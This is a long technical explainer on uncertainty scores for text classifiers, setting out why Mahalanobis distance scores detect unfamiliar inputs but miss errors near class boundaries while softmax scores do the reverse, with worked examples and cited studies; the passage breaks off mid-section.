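# Why density-based scores detect unfamiliar text but miss errors on familiar text

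## Two kinds of failure and two kinds of score

Text classification means assigning a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. The neural networks usually used for this return a category for every input, even when none fits. Uncertainty estimation adds a number to each prediction that should be high when the prediction is unreliable, so that the system can abstain or pass the case to a person. A well-known way to get this number is to train several models and compare their answers, but this takes a lot of computation. Two methods that take less need only one run of one model. They measure either how evenly the output probabilities are spread over the categories or how far the model's internal representation of the text is from its representations of the training texts.

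Suppose a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews labeled positive or negative receives a review that calls the acting superb and the last hour a slog. The training data contain many similar reviews, some labeled positive and some negative. Another thousand would not help much, because the text doesn't determine the label. Whichever label the classifier returns has a good chance of being wrong.

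Suppose somebody pastes a legal contract into the film-review classifier. A contract isn't a film review, but the classifier can only output positive or negative, so it returns one of them. Nothing in training fixed what the output for a contract should be. It might be 51% positive or 99% positive, and neither figure would be useful to the user. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a classifier of handwritten digits. When its input is a photograph of an animal, the probability of each label has no meaningful interpretation.

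### From text to two scores

Most current text classifiers are transformers, which start with a list of numbers for each word or word fragment (a token) and revise each list at every layer using the others. Developers usually begin with a model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on labeled examples of the task. To represent the whole text with one list, the network either takes the list for a special token at the start or averages the lists for the tokens. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter that sorts inputs to language models into safe and unsafe, uses the average. This single list is the feature vector, written h. It usually comes from the last hidden layer, just before the output, and has several hundred entries in a model of ordinary size.

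The output layer computes one number per class, the logit, by taking a weighted sum of the entries of h and adding a constant. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which yields positive probabilities that add up to one. If the mixed review gets logits of 0.2 for positive and 0 for negative, its probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. A rave review with logits of 4 and 0 gets 0.98 and 0.02.

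A softmax score is any uncertainty score that one reads from these probabilities, and two are common:

softmax response = 1 − (largest class probability)

entropy = − (sum over classes of p × log p)

The mixed review has a softmax response of 0.45 and an entropy (with natural logarithms) of about 0.69, close to the maximum for two classes. The rave has a softmax response of 0.02 and an entropy of 0.09. The two formulas always rank texts in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three or more. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same softmax response as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 but a lower entropy.

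The distance score leaves the probabilities aside and works on h. The version in general use comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and one fits it after training has finished, without touching the classifier's weights. Run every training text through the network once and store its feature vector. Average the vectors of each class c to get that class's centroid, μ_c. Then subtract from each training vector the centroid of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from what remains, pooling all the classes:

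Σ = (1/N) × sum over the N training texts of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the text's own class

This matrix records how widely the vectors scatter around their centroids in each direction, and which entries vary together. A new text with feature vector h then receives the score

distance score = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid. The inverse covariance makes it differ from an ordinary distance. In two dimensions, if the training vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, then a step of length 2 along the first axis costs 1 and the same step along the second costs 4. A displacement counts for more in a direction in which training vectors seldom stray. The minimum means that a text need only lie near one class, whichever that is, to count as familiar.

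Lee and colleagues chose this formula because class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax layer when the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share one covariance. The feature vectors of a trained softmax classifier might therefore roughly follow such distributions, in which case a large distance means a low probability density. The distance score is the best known of the density-based scores, which treat an input as uncertain when its feature vector lies where training vectors are rare. It remains in use. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the same squared distance to the nearest class center, and *AdaptiveGuard* takes its square root, which leaves the ranking of texts unchanged.

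### Two tasks and how to grade them

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) sets out the two problems that such scores are supposed to solve. In misclassification detection, all the test texts come from the same distribution as the training data, and the positive cases are the wrong predictions (in-domain errors), which a good score should rank highest. In out-of-distribution detection, the tester mixes in text from a domain, topic or class that the training data did not cover, and the positive cases are these unfamiliar inputs, regardless of whether the classifier got the familiar ones right.

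If the classifier gets the mixed review wrong, that review is a positive case in misclassification detection and a negative case in out-of-distribution detection. A score that ranks it as highly suspect therefore does better on the first task and worse on the second. A classifier in public use will receive both mixed reviews and contracts, but most research treats the two tasks as separate problems, as Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. In their image experiments, a training method called CutMix improved the detection of unfamiliar pictures but worsened the ranking of errors on familiar ones.

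Papers on this topic often use two measures of success, and five reviews are enough to compute both. The table lists the reviews from least to most uncertain. In each row, the last two columns show the result of accepting the predictions up to and including that row and rejecting the rest.

| Review | Uncertainty | Prediction | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | right | 0 | 0 |
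| B | 0.10 | right | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | wrong | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.30 | right | 1 | 1/4 |
| E | 0.45 | wrong | 2 | 2/5 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The two errors and three correct predictions here form six pairs. The error scores higher in every pair except C against D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. If C and E were contracts and the other three were reviews, the same arithmetic would give an AUROC of 0.83 for out-of-distribution detection. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare methods whose scores have different scales, such as a distance that runs into the hundreds and a probability below one.

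The risk-coverage area summarizes a classifier's performance across every possible level of rejection. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system accepts and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate when answers are graded only as right or wrong. The risk-coverage area is the area under the curve of risk against coverage, and lower is better. Averaging the last column of the table gives about 0.20. The best possible order, with both errors at the bottom, would give 0.13, and the worst would give 0.71. Adding up the error counts instead gives 4, against a best of 3 and a worst of 9.

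Papers compute the area under the risk-coverage curve on different scales. Li and colleagues integrate the error rate over coverage from zero to one, while *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) describes a cumulative sum of losses, which grows with the dataset unless it is normalized. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023), the same softmax response on the same type of model has an area of about 27 on a toxicity dataset and about 3,529 on one drawn from Amazon. Such values can be compared only within one dataset. The area also depends on accuracy, so a classifier that makes fewer mistakes tends to have a smaller area even if its score ranks those mistakes no better. AUROC does not reward accuracy as directly,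 which matters when a method changes both the classifier and the score.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually call the uncertainty about the mixed review aleatoric and the uncertainty about the contract epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for it: if one could collect many labels for the same input, they would differ, and more data would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data near the input. It is high for an input unlike anything in the training set, and it falls once the developers add that input and retrain. They could handle the contract by adding contracts to the training data under a third label, but no comparable fix exists for the mixed review.

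Researchers usually use the softmax score to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the density-based score to measure epistemic uncertainty, because the two respond differently to more data. Where training labels split evenly, training pushes the class probabilities toward an even split, and more such examples keep them there. But a feature vector far from all the others is no longer far once similar texts are added to the training set. Mukhoti and colleagues checked this on images, using a set of handwritten digits to which they had added ambiguous ones. As they trained on larger portions of the set, feature density rose while softmax entropy stayed roughly constant.

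Vazhentsev and colleagues (2022) made the same distinction for text. They wrote that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires modeling only epistemic uncertainty, whereas detecting misclassifications requires modeling aleatoric uncertainty as well. Benchmarks now use this distinction in their rules. The image benchmark in *probly*, a software package by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), ranks predictions by total uncertainty when the task is to reject likely errors and by epistemic uncertainty when the task is to detect unfamiliar images. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at rejecting errors, but several methods, including ensembles of networks, clearly beat it at detecting images far from the training data.

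Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modeling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the information it receives. For example, if the sentiment classifier received the star rating along with the text, much of its uncertainty about the mixed review would disappear. The labels help explain why a score might do well on one task and badly on the other, but they cannot establish that it does.

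### A claim that could be false

Hendrycks and Gimpel initially used one score, the largest softmax probability, to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs, and on text it did respectably at each. With a simple classifier of IMDB film reviews, it reached an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors and 0.95 for telling film reviews from product reviews. Two years later Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score for image classifiers, arguing that abnormal inputs are easier to detect from the features than from an output layer overfitted to the labels. They tested it on detecting unfamiliar images, detecting images altered by an attacker to fool the classifier, and adding new classes, but not on ranking ordinary mistakes. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied the score to fine-tuned transformers, where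 it outperformed the softmax baseline at finding requests that a dialog system does not support. The following year Vazhentsev and colleagues applied the score, which had not been designed for ranking errors, to misclassification detection on text.

This history has led to a belief that each score is good at one task and poor at the other. Kotelevskii and colleagues open their paper with an example in which the softmax response and the Mahalanobis score each perform well on only one of the two tasks, so the user has to pick a score to suit the problem. For text, Vazhentsev and colleagues wrote in the 2023 paper that density methods are poor estimators of uncertainty inside the training distribution. However, their own tables include datasets on which the distance score ranks in-domain errors better than the softmax response does.

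Experiments can test this belief by computing both scores from a single fine-tuned transformer. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text, the distance score should have the higher AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On familiar text alone, the softmax score should have the higher AUROC for detecting errors and the smaller area under the risk-coverage curve. The belief is wrong if, across ordinary text datasets, the distance score ranks in-domain errors as well as the softmax score does, or the softmax score detects unfamiliar text as well as the distance score does.

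## Why a distance score misses errors near a class boundary

Under a simple model of the feature vectors, the distance score and the class probabilities both come from the squared Mahalanobis distances between a text and each class centroid. The distance score is the smallest of these distances, while the class probabilities depend only on the differences between them. A text on the border between two classes is equally far from both centroids, but it can still be close to both.

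### Level and difference

We assume, as Lee and colleagues did when they proposed the score, that the feature vectors of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution around a centroid μ_c, with the same covariance Σ for every class. We also assume that the classes are equally common. The squared distance from a feature vector h to the centroid of class c is D_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The density of class c at h is a constant times exp(−D_c/2), with the same constant for every class because Σ is the same. Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities by dividing each one by their sum:

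p(c | h) = exp(−D_c/2) / (sum over classes k of exp(−D_k/2))

Adding a number t to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of each class probability by exp(−t/2). This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change, but the distance score rises by t. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−(D_2 − D_1)/2)), which depends only on the difference between the squared distances.

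Multiplying out D_c shows how such a shared amount arises:

D_c = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h does not depend on the class c, so it adds the same amount to the distance from every class. Lee and colleagues cancel this term in their supplement to reach the softmax form that motivated the score. But their score still includes the term, even though the class probabilities do not depend on it.

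In this invented example, feature vectors have only two entries. The centroid for negative reviews is at (−2, 0) and the centroid for positive reviews is at (2, 0). Σ is the identity matrix, so squared distances are ordinary squared Euclidean distances. This classifier gets about 2.3% of its texts wrong. The table gives the quantities used to compute both scores at three points.

| Feature vector | Squared distance to negative | Squared distance to positive | Distance score | Largest class probability |
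|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.9997 |
| (2, 10) | 116 | 100 | 100 | 0.9997 |

The distance score is 4 at both (0, 0) and (2, 2), but the prediction at (0, 0) has a 50% chance of being right, while the prediction at (2, 2) is almost certainly right. At (2, 10), far from any training text, the score is 25 times as large, but the class probabilities are the same as at (2, 2). They depend only on the difference between the squared distances to the two class means, which is always eight times the first coordinate, so the second coordinate doesn't affect them.

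A real output layer has the same property even if the features are not Gaussian. Its logits are weighted sums of the entries of h, so with two classes the probabilities depend on h only along one direction, the difference between the two weight vectors. In a network with 768 features, h can change in the other 767 directions without affecting the probabilities. The distance score adds up contributions from all 768 directions.

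### From two dimensions to 768

In the two-dimensional illustration, a text at the midpoint is slightly unusual, since only about 14% of the texts in each class lie further from their own centroid. With the several hundred features of a real transformer, a text at the midpoint may not be unusual at all.

Suppose that h has d entries and that the two centroids are Δ standard deviations apart. For a typical text, the squared distance to its own centroid is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, which has mean d and variance 2d. Compare this with a boundary text that lies exactly halfway along the line between the centroids and varies like any other text in the remaining d − 1 directions. The line contributes (Δ/2)², or Δ²/4, to its squared distance, and the other directions contribute d − 1 on average. The boundary text therefore scores higher than the typical text by Δ²/4 − 1 on average.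 The gap between one randomly chosen boundary text and one randomly chosen typical text has a variance of about 4d, hence a standard deviation of about 2√d. When d is large the gap is close to normally distributed, so the chance that the boundary text has the higher score is

AUROC ≈ Φ((Δ²/4 − 1) / (2√d))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Distance between centroids, Δ | AUROC with 50 features | AUROC with 768 features |
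|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With 768 features, the squared distances of typical texts have a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of about 39. At Δ = 4, a boundary text's squared distance is only 3 above that mean on average, so the distance score is barely better than guessing. The softmax score would have an AUROC of 1 on the same task, because the boundary text gets a probability of exactly 0.5 and practically every other text gets more. Actual errors are slightly harder for the distance score to detect than exact midpoints, because a text that has crossed the boundary lies closer to the wrong centroid. Averaged over all such texts at Δ = 4, the distance score's AUROC is about 0.51.

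At Δ = 20 the same formula gives 0.96. The distance score should therefore miss boundary errors when the classes are broad or close together and catch them when the classes are tight and far apart, which is one reason researchers have tried training penalties that tighten the classes. But two Gaussian classes that far apart would almost never produce a text halfway between them, since the midpoint is ten standard deviations from each centroid. Any text that did land there would be unlike both classes, and the distance score would be detecting it as an unfamiliar input.

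Ambiguous texts in the training data also limit how large Δ can get. Suppose a fraction f of each class's training texts sits at the midpoint between the two centroids. These texts bring the centroids closer together and increase the variance in Σ along the line between them. As a result, the midpoint's squared distance to either centroid along that line must stay below (1 − f)/f, no matter how far apart the remaining texts are. If one training text in five is ambiguous, Δ can't exceed 4. If one in a hundred is, Δ can reach almost 20. The distance score should therefore be worst at ranking errors on tasks with many ambiguous texts, because training on them makes the region between the classes familiar.

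A simulation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) can be used to check this arithmetic on unfamiliar inputs instead of boundary texts. The familiar points had 1,024 coordinates and came from two classes, centered at −1 and 1 in the first coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.25. The unfamiliar points were centered at −3 and 3 in the first coordinate and followed the same distribution as the classes in the other 1,023. Their centers were thus eight standard deviations from the nearest centroid, and the first coordinate alone separated them from the familiar points. The distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.83, as the calculation above predicts: the average gap is 64, its standard deviation is about 66, and Φ(64/66) is 0.83. The distance score can therefore miss unfamiliar inputs as well as errors if only a few directions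 set them apart.

### Which directions carry the signal

The distance score often detects unfamiliar inputs well because they tend to differ from the training data in many directions at once, including directions unrelated to the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, showed this on images. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and split its 512 feature directions by how much the training vectors varied along them. A simple classifier using only the nine directions with the most variance was right 94.1% of the time, as accurate as one using all 512. A classifier using only the other 503 directions was right 20.5% of the time.

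Kamoi and Kobayashi then computed the distance score on each group of directions and used it to detect photographs of house numbers. The nine directions of greatest variance gave an AUROC of 0.88, and the other 503 gave 0.94, the same as the full score. A version that discards the class labels and measures the distance to a single overall mean also reached 0.94. Since discarding the labels didn't reduce performance, the score probably doesn't depend on information about the boundary between classes.

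But the result depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. Ren and colleagues trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it on the similar photographs of CIFAR-10. The 120 directions of greatest variance separated familiar from unfamiliar images, while the rest mostly added noise. The label-free distance scored 0.53, little better than guessing. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares several image networks and finds that directions of low variance dominate detection in some but not in others. The inverse covariance contributes to their dominance by giving them extra weight.

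Ren and colleagues proposed removing the shared part of the distance. Their relative Mahalanobis distance takes each D_c and subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. Directions in which the classes don't differ add about equally to both distances, so their contributions cancel. This raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1 in the simulation and from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR-100 network.

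In the two-dimensional illustration above, the relative distance behaves much more like a softmax score. The single Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0) and a variance of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The relative distance is 4 at the ambiguous point (0, 0) and −0.8 at (2, 2), so subtracting the shared part separates the boundary text from the text at (2, 2). But the relative distance is also −0.8 at (2, 10), so it no longer distinguishes that outlier from the text at (2, 2).

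*MahaVar* (2026) also uses the differences between classes. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, familiar images were much closer to one class than to the others, while the distances for unfamiliar images were more even. The method therefore uses the variance of the distances across classes alongside the smallest distance. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the variance unchanged, so it too is equal at (2, 2) and (2, 10) in the illustration, and it is zero at (0, 0). Including the smallest distance preserves the information about the outlier.

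### How real features depart from the Gaussian model

The derivation assumes Gaussian classes with one shared covariance, and real networks often violate both assumptions. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that a softmax layer classifies largely by the angle of the feature vector. The classes therefore tend to spread out from the origin like spokes, each elongated in its own direction, so no single covariance matrix can describe them all.

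In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured how far the features of large image networks depart from the assumption that classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. If the features were Gaussian, the lengths of the feature vectors in a class would cluster tightly around one value. In a network called SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and the features had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The spread of individual classes also differed from the shared covariance. On a measure of this difference, where zero means perfect agreement, SwinV2-B scored 0.26, while a network with nearly Gaussian features scored 0.05. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the distance score accepted 58% of the unfamiliar images on SwinV2-B and 31% on the nearly Gaussian network, even though SwinV2-B was the more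 accurate classifier.

They also found that on SwinV2-B the distance score rose with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the image was familiar. This variation in distance is unrelated to whether the input is unfamiliar or the prediction is wrong. Scaling every feature vector to the same length before fitting the Gaussians reduced the deviation for SwinV2-B from 0.26 to 0.12 and consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

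These departures change the AUROC formula more than they change the cancellation. The average squared distance between a training vector and its own centroid equals d for any distribution, because Σ is computed from the same vectors. The formula relies on the Gaussian assumption for the standard deviation around that average. Heavy tails make the standard deviation larger, so the formula overstates how well the score detects a boundary text's few extra units of squared distance. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would no longer cancel, and the Gaussian model's class probabilities would also depend on the level. The probabilities from the network's output layer would still not depend on it, because the logits would remain weighted sums.

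Fine-tuning a text model can also change which features vary. Ren and colleagues applied both distances to BERT on CLINC, a collection of requests to a dialog system, where the unfamiliar inputs are requests the system doesn't support. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.75 and the relative distance 0.92. Afterward both had 0.98. They conjecture that after fine-tuning most of the features helped to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which left the relative distance little to correct. But a gap remained in a BERT-style model they trained on bacterial DNA sequences, where the ordinary distance ended at 0.56 and the relative distance at 0.72. So how much the signal is diluted doesn't depend only on the number of features. These tests also measured how well the distances detect unfamiliar inputs, not how well they detect errors.

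### Objective mismatch

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that a single model generally can't supply both kinds of uncertainty, even if one fits a better density and computes the class probabilities from it. They call the reason objective mismatch. Their argument concerns mixture models, which describe the feature vectors as a blend of distributions, here with one component per class.

Training an ordinary classifier maximizes the average of log p(y | h), the log probability of the correct label y given the feature vector h. This average is highest when the predicted probabilities equal the true label frequencies at each h. If 55% of reviews with a certain feature vector are positive, the best predicted probability of a positive label is 0.55. A density estimator instead maximizes the average of log q(h), which doesn't involve the labels and is highest when q matches the true density of the feature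 vectors.

Fitting one Gaussian to each labeled class maximizes the average log probability of labels and features together, and this splits into a sum:

log q(y, h) = log q(y | h) + log q(h)

When a sum of two terms is at its maximum, the slopes of the terms are either both zero or equal and opposite. If they are equal and opposite, any small adjustment that improves the class probabilities makes the density worse. Mukhoti and colleagues show that for such a mixture both terms can be at their best only if the classes are separated so completely that a mixture fitted without labels would still give each class its own component. The classes can't be separated this completely when some examples are ambiguous.

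They illustrate the conflict with two-dimensional points from three Gaussian classes, where 4% of the points have noisy labels. The table shows the average loss (the negative log probability, so lower is better) for three ways of fitting the mixture.

| Mixture fitted to | Loss on labels given features | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given features | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Labels and features together | 0.217 | 4.758 |
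| Features alone | not applicable | 4.707 |

The Gaussians must overlap wherever the label is uncertain, and if that region is wide, the overlap spreads their density over areas with few points. Gaussians fitted jointly to the points and labels are tighter and describe the points better, but the region where they give an uncertain label is too narrow. Mukhoti and colleagues mark one ambiguous point that has high entropy under the mixture fitted to the labels and almost none under the joint fit.

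On a real image network tested with CIFAR-10, class probabilities from the fitted Gaussians were almost as accurate as those from the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%). But their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the softmax layer. The proposition also has limits, which are explicit in its proof, because a more flexible model that places a narrow Gaussian on every training example can fit the training set's labels and features together.

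Objective mismatch, a separate problem from the cancellation of shared distance, explains why a single mixture is a compromise as both a classifier and a density. But even a perfect density would not identify ambiguous texts, because q(h) contains no information about labels. Mukhoti and colleagues' proof mentions samples drawn from one Gaussian and labeled at random. Their density would be the same if a simple rule determined every label. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore keep the softmax layer for ambiguity and use the fitted density only for unfamiliarity.

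### Ambiguous digits and two moons

The same paper's set of ambiguous handwritten digits, Dirty-MNIST, shows the effect in a trained image network. Mukhoti and colleagues made each ambiguous digit by blending the internal representations of two different digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and decoding the blend into an image, such as one halfway between a 4 and a 9. They drew several labels for each image from the class probabilities predicted by an ensemble of classifiers. The training set contained 60,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones.

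They trained a network on this set and fitted one Gaussian per class to its features, each with its own covariance. The feature densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped, so density could not reliably tell them apart. Softmax entropy was low for the clear digits and high for the most ambiguous ones. Feature density did better on pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen, separating them from the digits with an AUROC of 0.999. Softmax entropy reached only 0.83 because many pictures of clothing had the same entropy as ambiguous digits.

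The density result depends on the training set, in which half of the images were ambiguous. An ambiguous test digit therefore had thousands of similar neighbors. A network trained only on clear digits might place the same image in a sparse region, where a density-based score could flag it. The bound on Δ predicts this pattern, although the image network's features may not satisfy the bound's assumptions.

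Vazhentsev and colleagues illustrate the same contrast in their 2023 paper on ambiguous text classification, using a toy dataset called two moons, in which points in the plane form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a classifier on 2,000 points and colored the plane by uncertainty. The distance score was high away from the crescents but low in the area between them, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong. Softmax response and entropy were high in that area. The figure shows that the two kinds of score can mark different regions, but a toy dataset can't show how many errors in real text fall in each.

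Vazhentsev and colleagues count a text as in-distribution if its density-based uncertainty is below a threshold, and as ambiguous if its softmax uncertainty is also above another threshold. Ambiguous in-distribution texts therefore have low density-based uncertainty by definition. Whether this matters for a given task depends on how many of the errors are on such texts. They describe one example from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity. The comment's distance score was low enough for it to count as in-distribution, its softmax uncertainty was high, and the classifier's prediction was wrong.

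### Errors that neither score can catch

Some errors occur far from any class boundary. Suppose a sarcastic review thanks the director for the best nap of the year, and the sentiment classifier gives it the feature vector (2, 0) from the two-dimensional illustration. The classifier wrongly predicts a positive review with probability 0.9997, and the distance score is 0, its lowest possible value, so neither score reveals the error.

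If a sarcastic review and a sincere one have the same feature vector h, any score computed from h alone gives them the same uncertainty, no matter how well the density is fitted or the probabilities are calibrated. Either an earlier layer discarded the information that would separate them, or the network never extracted it.

The Gaussian model may understate how common confident errors are. With centroids four standard deviations apart, about three quarters of the errors receive a top probability below 0.9, and only about one in 700 lies beyond the wrong centroid. Real classifiers can also make confident mistakes because of misleading words or faulty labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that texts with wrong labels, or with labels that reproduce stereotypes, can have low uncertainty. For example, a comment that annotators wrongly marked as toxic may lie well inside the cluster of harmless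 comments. If it is in the test set and the classifier correctly labels it harmless, that prediction counts as an error, and neither score will rank it as suspect. If many similar comments in the training set carry the same wrong label, the classifier can learn to repeat the mistake with high confidence on familiar texts.

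## Why softmax scores find ambiguous text and miss unfamiliar text

Training moves the class probabilities toward the label frequencies, so the softmax score is high for texts like the mixed film review. But training does this only for texts similar to those in the training set. For a contract, the classifier applies a formula fitted to film reviews, and the probabilities can be anything from an even split to near certainty.

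### What the training loss rewards

Developers usually train a classifier by minimizing cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. This loss is lowest when the probabilities match the label frequencies, and it penalizes overconfidence steeply. Suppose 100 training reviews have almost the same feature vector and 55 of them are positive. If the classifier gives them all a 0.98 probability of being positive, the average loss is 1.77, mainly because each of the 45 negative reviews has a loss of −log 0.02, or 3.9. With a probability of 0.55, the average loss is only 0.69. At a predicted probability p, the slope of the average loss with respect to the positive logit is p − 0.55, so training moves p toward 0.55 from either side.

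This argument assumes that the network can't separate the 100 reviews. A large network trained for long enough can give them different feature vectors and fit every label with near certainty, and its softmax score may then be low on ambiguous text too. This did not happen on Dirty-MNIST, the digit dataset in which half the images are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three different networks on it, and the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy on test digits was only 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

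In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT to tell simple sentences from complex ones. Softmax response did well on nearly all of their measures of error ranking and calibration. But softmax scores became less reliable when the sentences came from another domain or when training data were scarce.

### Confidence away from the data

Cross-entropy is an average over the training texts, so a region of feature space without any training texts adds nothing to it. The network can give any probabilities there at no cost. What it does give depends on the formula of the output layer. With two classes,

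log(p₁/p₂) = (w₁ − w₂)ᵀh + (b₁ − b₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities, w₁ and w₂ the weight vectors, and b₁ and b₂ the added constants. Moving h a distance t in the direction u changes the left-hand side by t(w₁ − w₂)ᵀu. If u points toward class 1, the log odds rise in a straight line without limit, and the probability of class 2 shrinks exponentially.

In the two-dimensional illustration from the previous section, the log odds are four times the first coordinate. The table shows a feature vector moving from the boundary to the centroid for positive reviews, at (2, 0), and then past it.

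| Feature vector | Softmax response | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 0.018 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.0003 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 0.0000001 | 4 |
| (20, 0) | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 324 |

The text at (20, 0) resembles no film review, yet it has the lowest softmax score in the table. Its squared distances are 324 to the positive centroid and 484 to the negative one, so it is very improbable under either class. But it is e⁸⁰ times as probable under the positive class as under the negative one, and only that ratio affects the class probabilities.

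In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) work out where a feature vector must land for each kind of score to flag it. A density-based score flags any vector outside the training clusters. With a threshold set above the scores of 95% of the training data, a softmax score flags only vectors close to a boundary between classes. In the illustration, these vectors lie in a thin strip of an unlimited plane, where the first coordinate is between about −0.42 and 0.42.

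Real text classifiers can't extrapolate as freely. Pearce and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Hein and colleagues that a network built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, becomes arbitrarily confident when any input is multiplied by a large enough number. But a text can't be multiplied by a number, and models such as BERT rescale their vectors at the end of every layer, which limits how long the vectors can get.

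Confidence on unfamiliar text can still be extreme within those bounds. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports on a classifier that separates human from machine writing. It was tested on ten domains, each left out of training in turn, and performed well below its usual level on all ten. Yet its probability was at most 0.05 or at least 0.95 for 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts. Tiny differences among these probabilities might still rank the texts usefully, but a rule that accepts every prediction above 95% confidence would have accepted nearly all of them.

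### Five networks and one gap

Networks that fit the training data equally well can differ where there are no data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on points along a line, with each point labeled 0 or 1. Both labels occurred from −4.5 to −3.5 and from 3.5 to 4.5, and all five networks had high entropy there. There were no training points from −2 to 2, and at a given point in this gap, entropy could be low in one network, high in another and intermediate in a third.

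Suppose two sentiment classifiers both give the mixed review a 0.5 probability of being positive, but for the contract one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 for each text, with an entropy of 0.69. A single network's entropy, however, is 0.69 for the review and 0.06 for the contract, so the contract would rank as the safer prediction under either network alone.

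Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version. The entropy of the averaged probabilities equals the average of the networks' own entropies plus a term that measures how much the networks disagree. If this total is the same for two inputs but the networks disagree more about one of them, the average of their own entropies must be lower for that input. At least one network must therefore give it a lower uncertainty score than the other input.

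The proof doesn't show how many networks will do this, and it holds only if they disagree. On the two-moons data, networks tend to extrapolate in the same way, and even the averaged entropy of three networks was high only along the boundary. But when Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 larger image networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on pictures of house numbers, the distribution of softmax entropy differed considerably between networks.

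### Why softmax scores still detect many unfamiliar inputs

Pearce and colleagues point out that softmax scores detect unfamiliar inputs on image benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, well above guessing, and that methods designed to improve on them typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute the softmax scores' performance to two properties of trained networks.

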